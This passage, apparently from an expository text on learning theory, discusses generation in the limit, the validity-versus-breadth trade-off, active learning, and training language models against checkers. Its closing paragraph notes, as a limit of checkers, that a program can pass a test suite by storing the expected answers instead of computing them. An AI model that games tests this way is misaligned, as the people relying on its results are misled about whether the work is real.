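The algorithm may produce only a small part of the language. In the progressions example, the rule that gives 19, 27 and 35 misses most of K if K contains all the odd numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which an image generator produces only a few kinds of image. Early on, the algorithm makes the opposite mistake and produces strings outside K, which they compare to hallucination. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) describes Kleinberg and Mullainathan's open question of whether some such trade-off is unavoidable. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports that Kalavasis and colleagues settled it for a large family of language models.

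We can show by contradiction that a trade-off exists. Suppose that, from some point on, a generator could produce every unseen string of K and nothing else, and that we can check whether it could produce any given string. We order all strings by length, then alphabetically. After n examples, we could pick the first candidate language that agrees with the generator and the examples on the first n strings. Every wrong candidate before K would eventually disagree and be ruled out, so our choice would settle on K. But that would identify the language, which is impossible for some lists of candidates, such as the arithmetic progressions. For these lists, every generator must sometimes fail to settle on exactly the right set of strings.

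The usual training loss penalises the two kinds of failure very differently. If a model assigns 10% of its probability to invalid texts and otherwise matches the true distribution, its KL divergence is only 0.15 bits per text. If it assigns zero probability to 10% of the valid texts, its KL divergence is infinite, however good its output looks. Training on this loss therefore favours breadth over validity, while a user who wants one correct program cares mostly about validity. A model that avoids stating birthdays it has never seen also loses breadth, because it excludes the valid texts that state them.

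### Choosing one's own examples

Stone's theorems also assume that the examples arrive at random. A learner that can run experiments or test its own programs chooses what to observe next, and how much this helps depends on the class of targets.

For smooth functions, letting the learner choose the inputs does not improve the rate. Kohler proved this for exact data, and the bump argument extends it to noisy data. However a learner distributes n observations over the cells of a grid, at least half the cells receive no more than twice the average number. If the bumps are small enough, those cells have too few observations to determine the directions of their bumps, and observations in other cells do not help.

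Choosing the examples helps a great deal when the task is to find the point between 0 and 1 where a label switches from "yes" to "no". After 20 random examples, the best guess at this threshold is off by 0.025 on average. A learner that can choose its examples asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval each time, and after 20 answers its error is less than one millionth.

Most problems do not offer such a large gain. Suppose a learner must find the smooth boundary of a "yes" region in d dimensions, with the space divided into cells of side h. The learner can concentrate on the cells near the boundary, but their number still grows like h^(−(d−1)), compared with about h^(−d) for all the others. Choosing examples therefore lowers the exponent only from d to d − 1, which hardly matters when d is 100.

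Letting the learner choose its examples can also remove a computational obstacle. In the earlier problem, the label depends on whether an unknown subset of the 1,024 inputs contains an odd number of 1s, and gradual search fails on random examples. A learner that can choose its examples can set one input to 1 and all others to 0. The label then shows whether that input belongs to the subset, so 1,024 such examples are enough to identify the subset.

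### Learning from a checker

Many current models receive further training on problems whose answers a program can check. The model proposes a solution, a test suite or proof checker accepts or rejects it, and training makes accepted solutions more likely. Zhao divides learning problems into five levels by their feedback, from none to immediate and certain verification, and places compilation and formal proofs at the top. Zhao predicts that, as models grow, they will improve more predictably on tasks with better feedback.

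The benefit depends on how often the model succeeds before this training begins. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 3,000 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success to learn from. But if it wrote 100-character programs at random from an alphabet of 100 characters, there would be 10^200 possibilities, and the checker would reject everything it produced. Pretraining on human text makes success frequent enough for the checker to be useful. This fits Zhao's observation that successful coding systems of this kind all start from a strong pretrained model. A pass or fail result also provides at most one bit of information per attempt, so methods that check individual steps can teach the model more.

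If a model trains on its own unchecked output, Stone's lower bound applies unchanged, because the whole procedure is still an estimator based on the original sample. An outside check can overcome this limit by adding information that was not in the sample, such as the result of running a program.

In mathematics, the axioms and rules of proof already determine which proofs are valid, so nobody has to estimate validity from a sample. The difficulty is in finding a proof, and earlier proofs help by showing where to look. A lower bound on learning an unknown function from random examples does not limit what a model can find through such a search.

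Zhao nevertheless writes that models based on statistical prediction cannot prove mathematical theorems, because proofs require logical certainty. This was already out of date, since experimental models had reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs. AI systems have since proved long-standing open conjectures. Next-token prediction does not have to be certain if a checker examines the finished proof. Zhao's own framework, which predicts reliable progress in formal theorem proving, fits these results better than the claim does.

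A model trained on accepted answers is also no longer being trained to match the distribution of human text, so the first premise of the optimistic argument does not apply to it. Zhao cites research by Cui and colleagues in which models trained this way produced an ever narrower range of outputs and lost the ability to explore alternatives. This is a practical example of the trade-off between validity and breadth.

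The quality of the checker then becomes the main limit. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but a test suite covers only some of the inputs a program may receive. As Zhao points out, a program can pass by storing the expected answers instead of computing them.
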